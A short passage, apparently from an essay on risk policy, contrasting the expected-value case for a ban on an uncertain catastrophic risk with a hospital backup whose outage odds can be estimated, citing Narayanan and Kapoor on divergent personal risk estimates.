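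The case for a ban depends much more on an unknown probability than the case for a hospital backup does. A ban that sacrifices 10 units of benefits to prevent a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile if the loss has more than a 1% chance of happening. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of such risks are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who estimates 0.1% would reject the ban and one who estimates 10% would support it. A hospital backup that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 is worthwhile if the chance of an outage is above 5%, and hospitals can estimate that chance from their own records.
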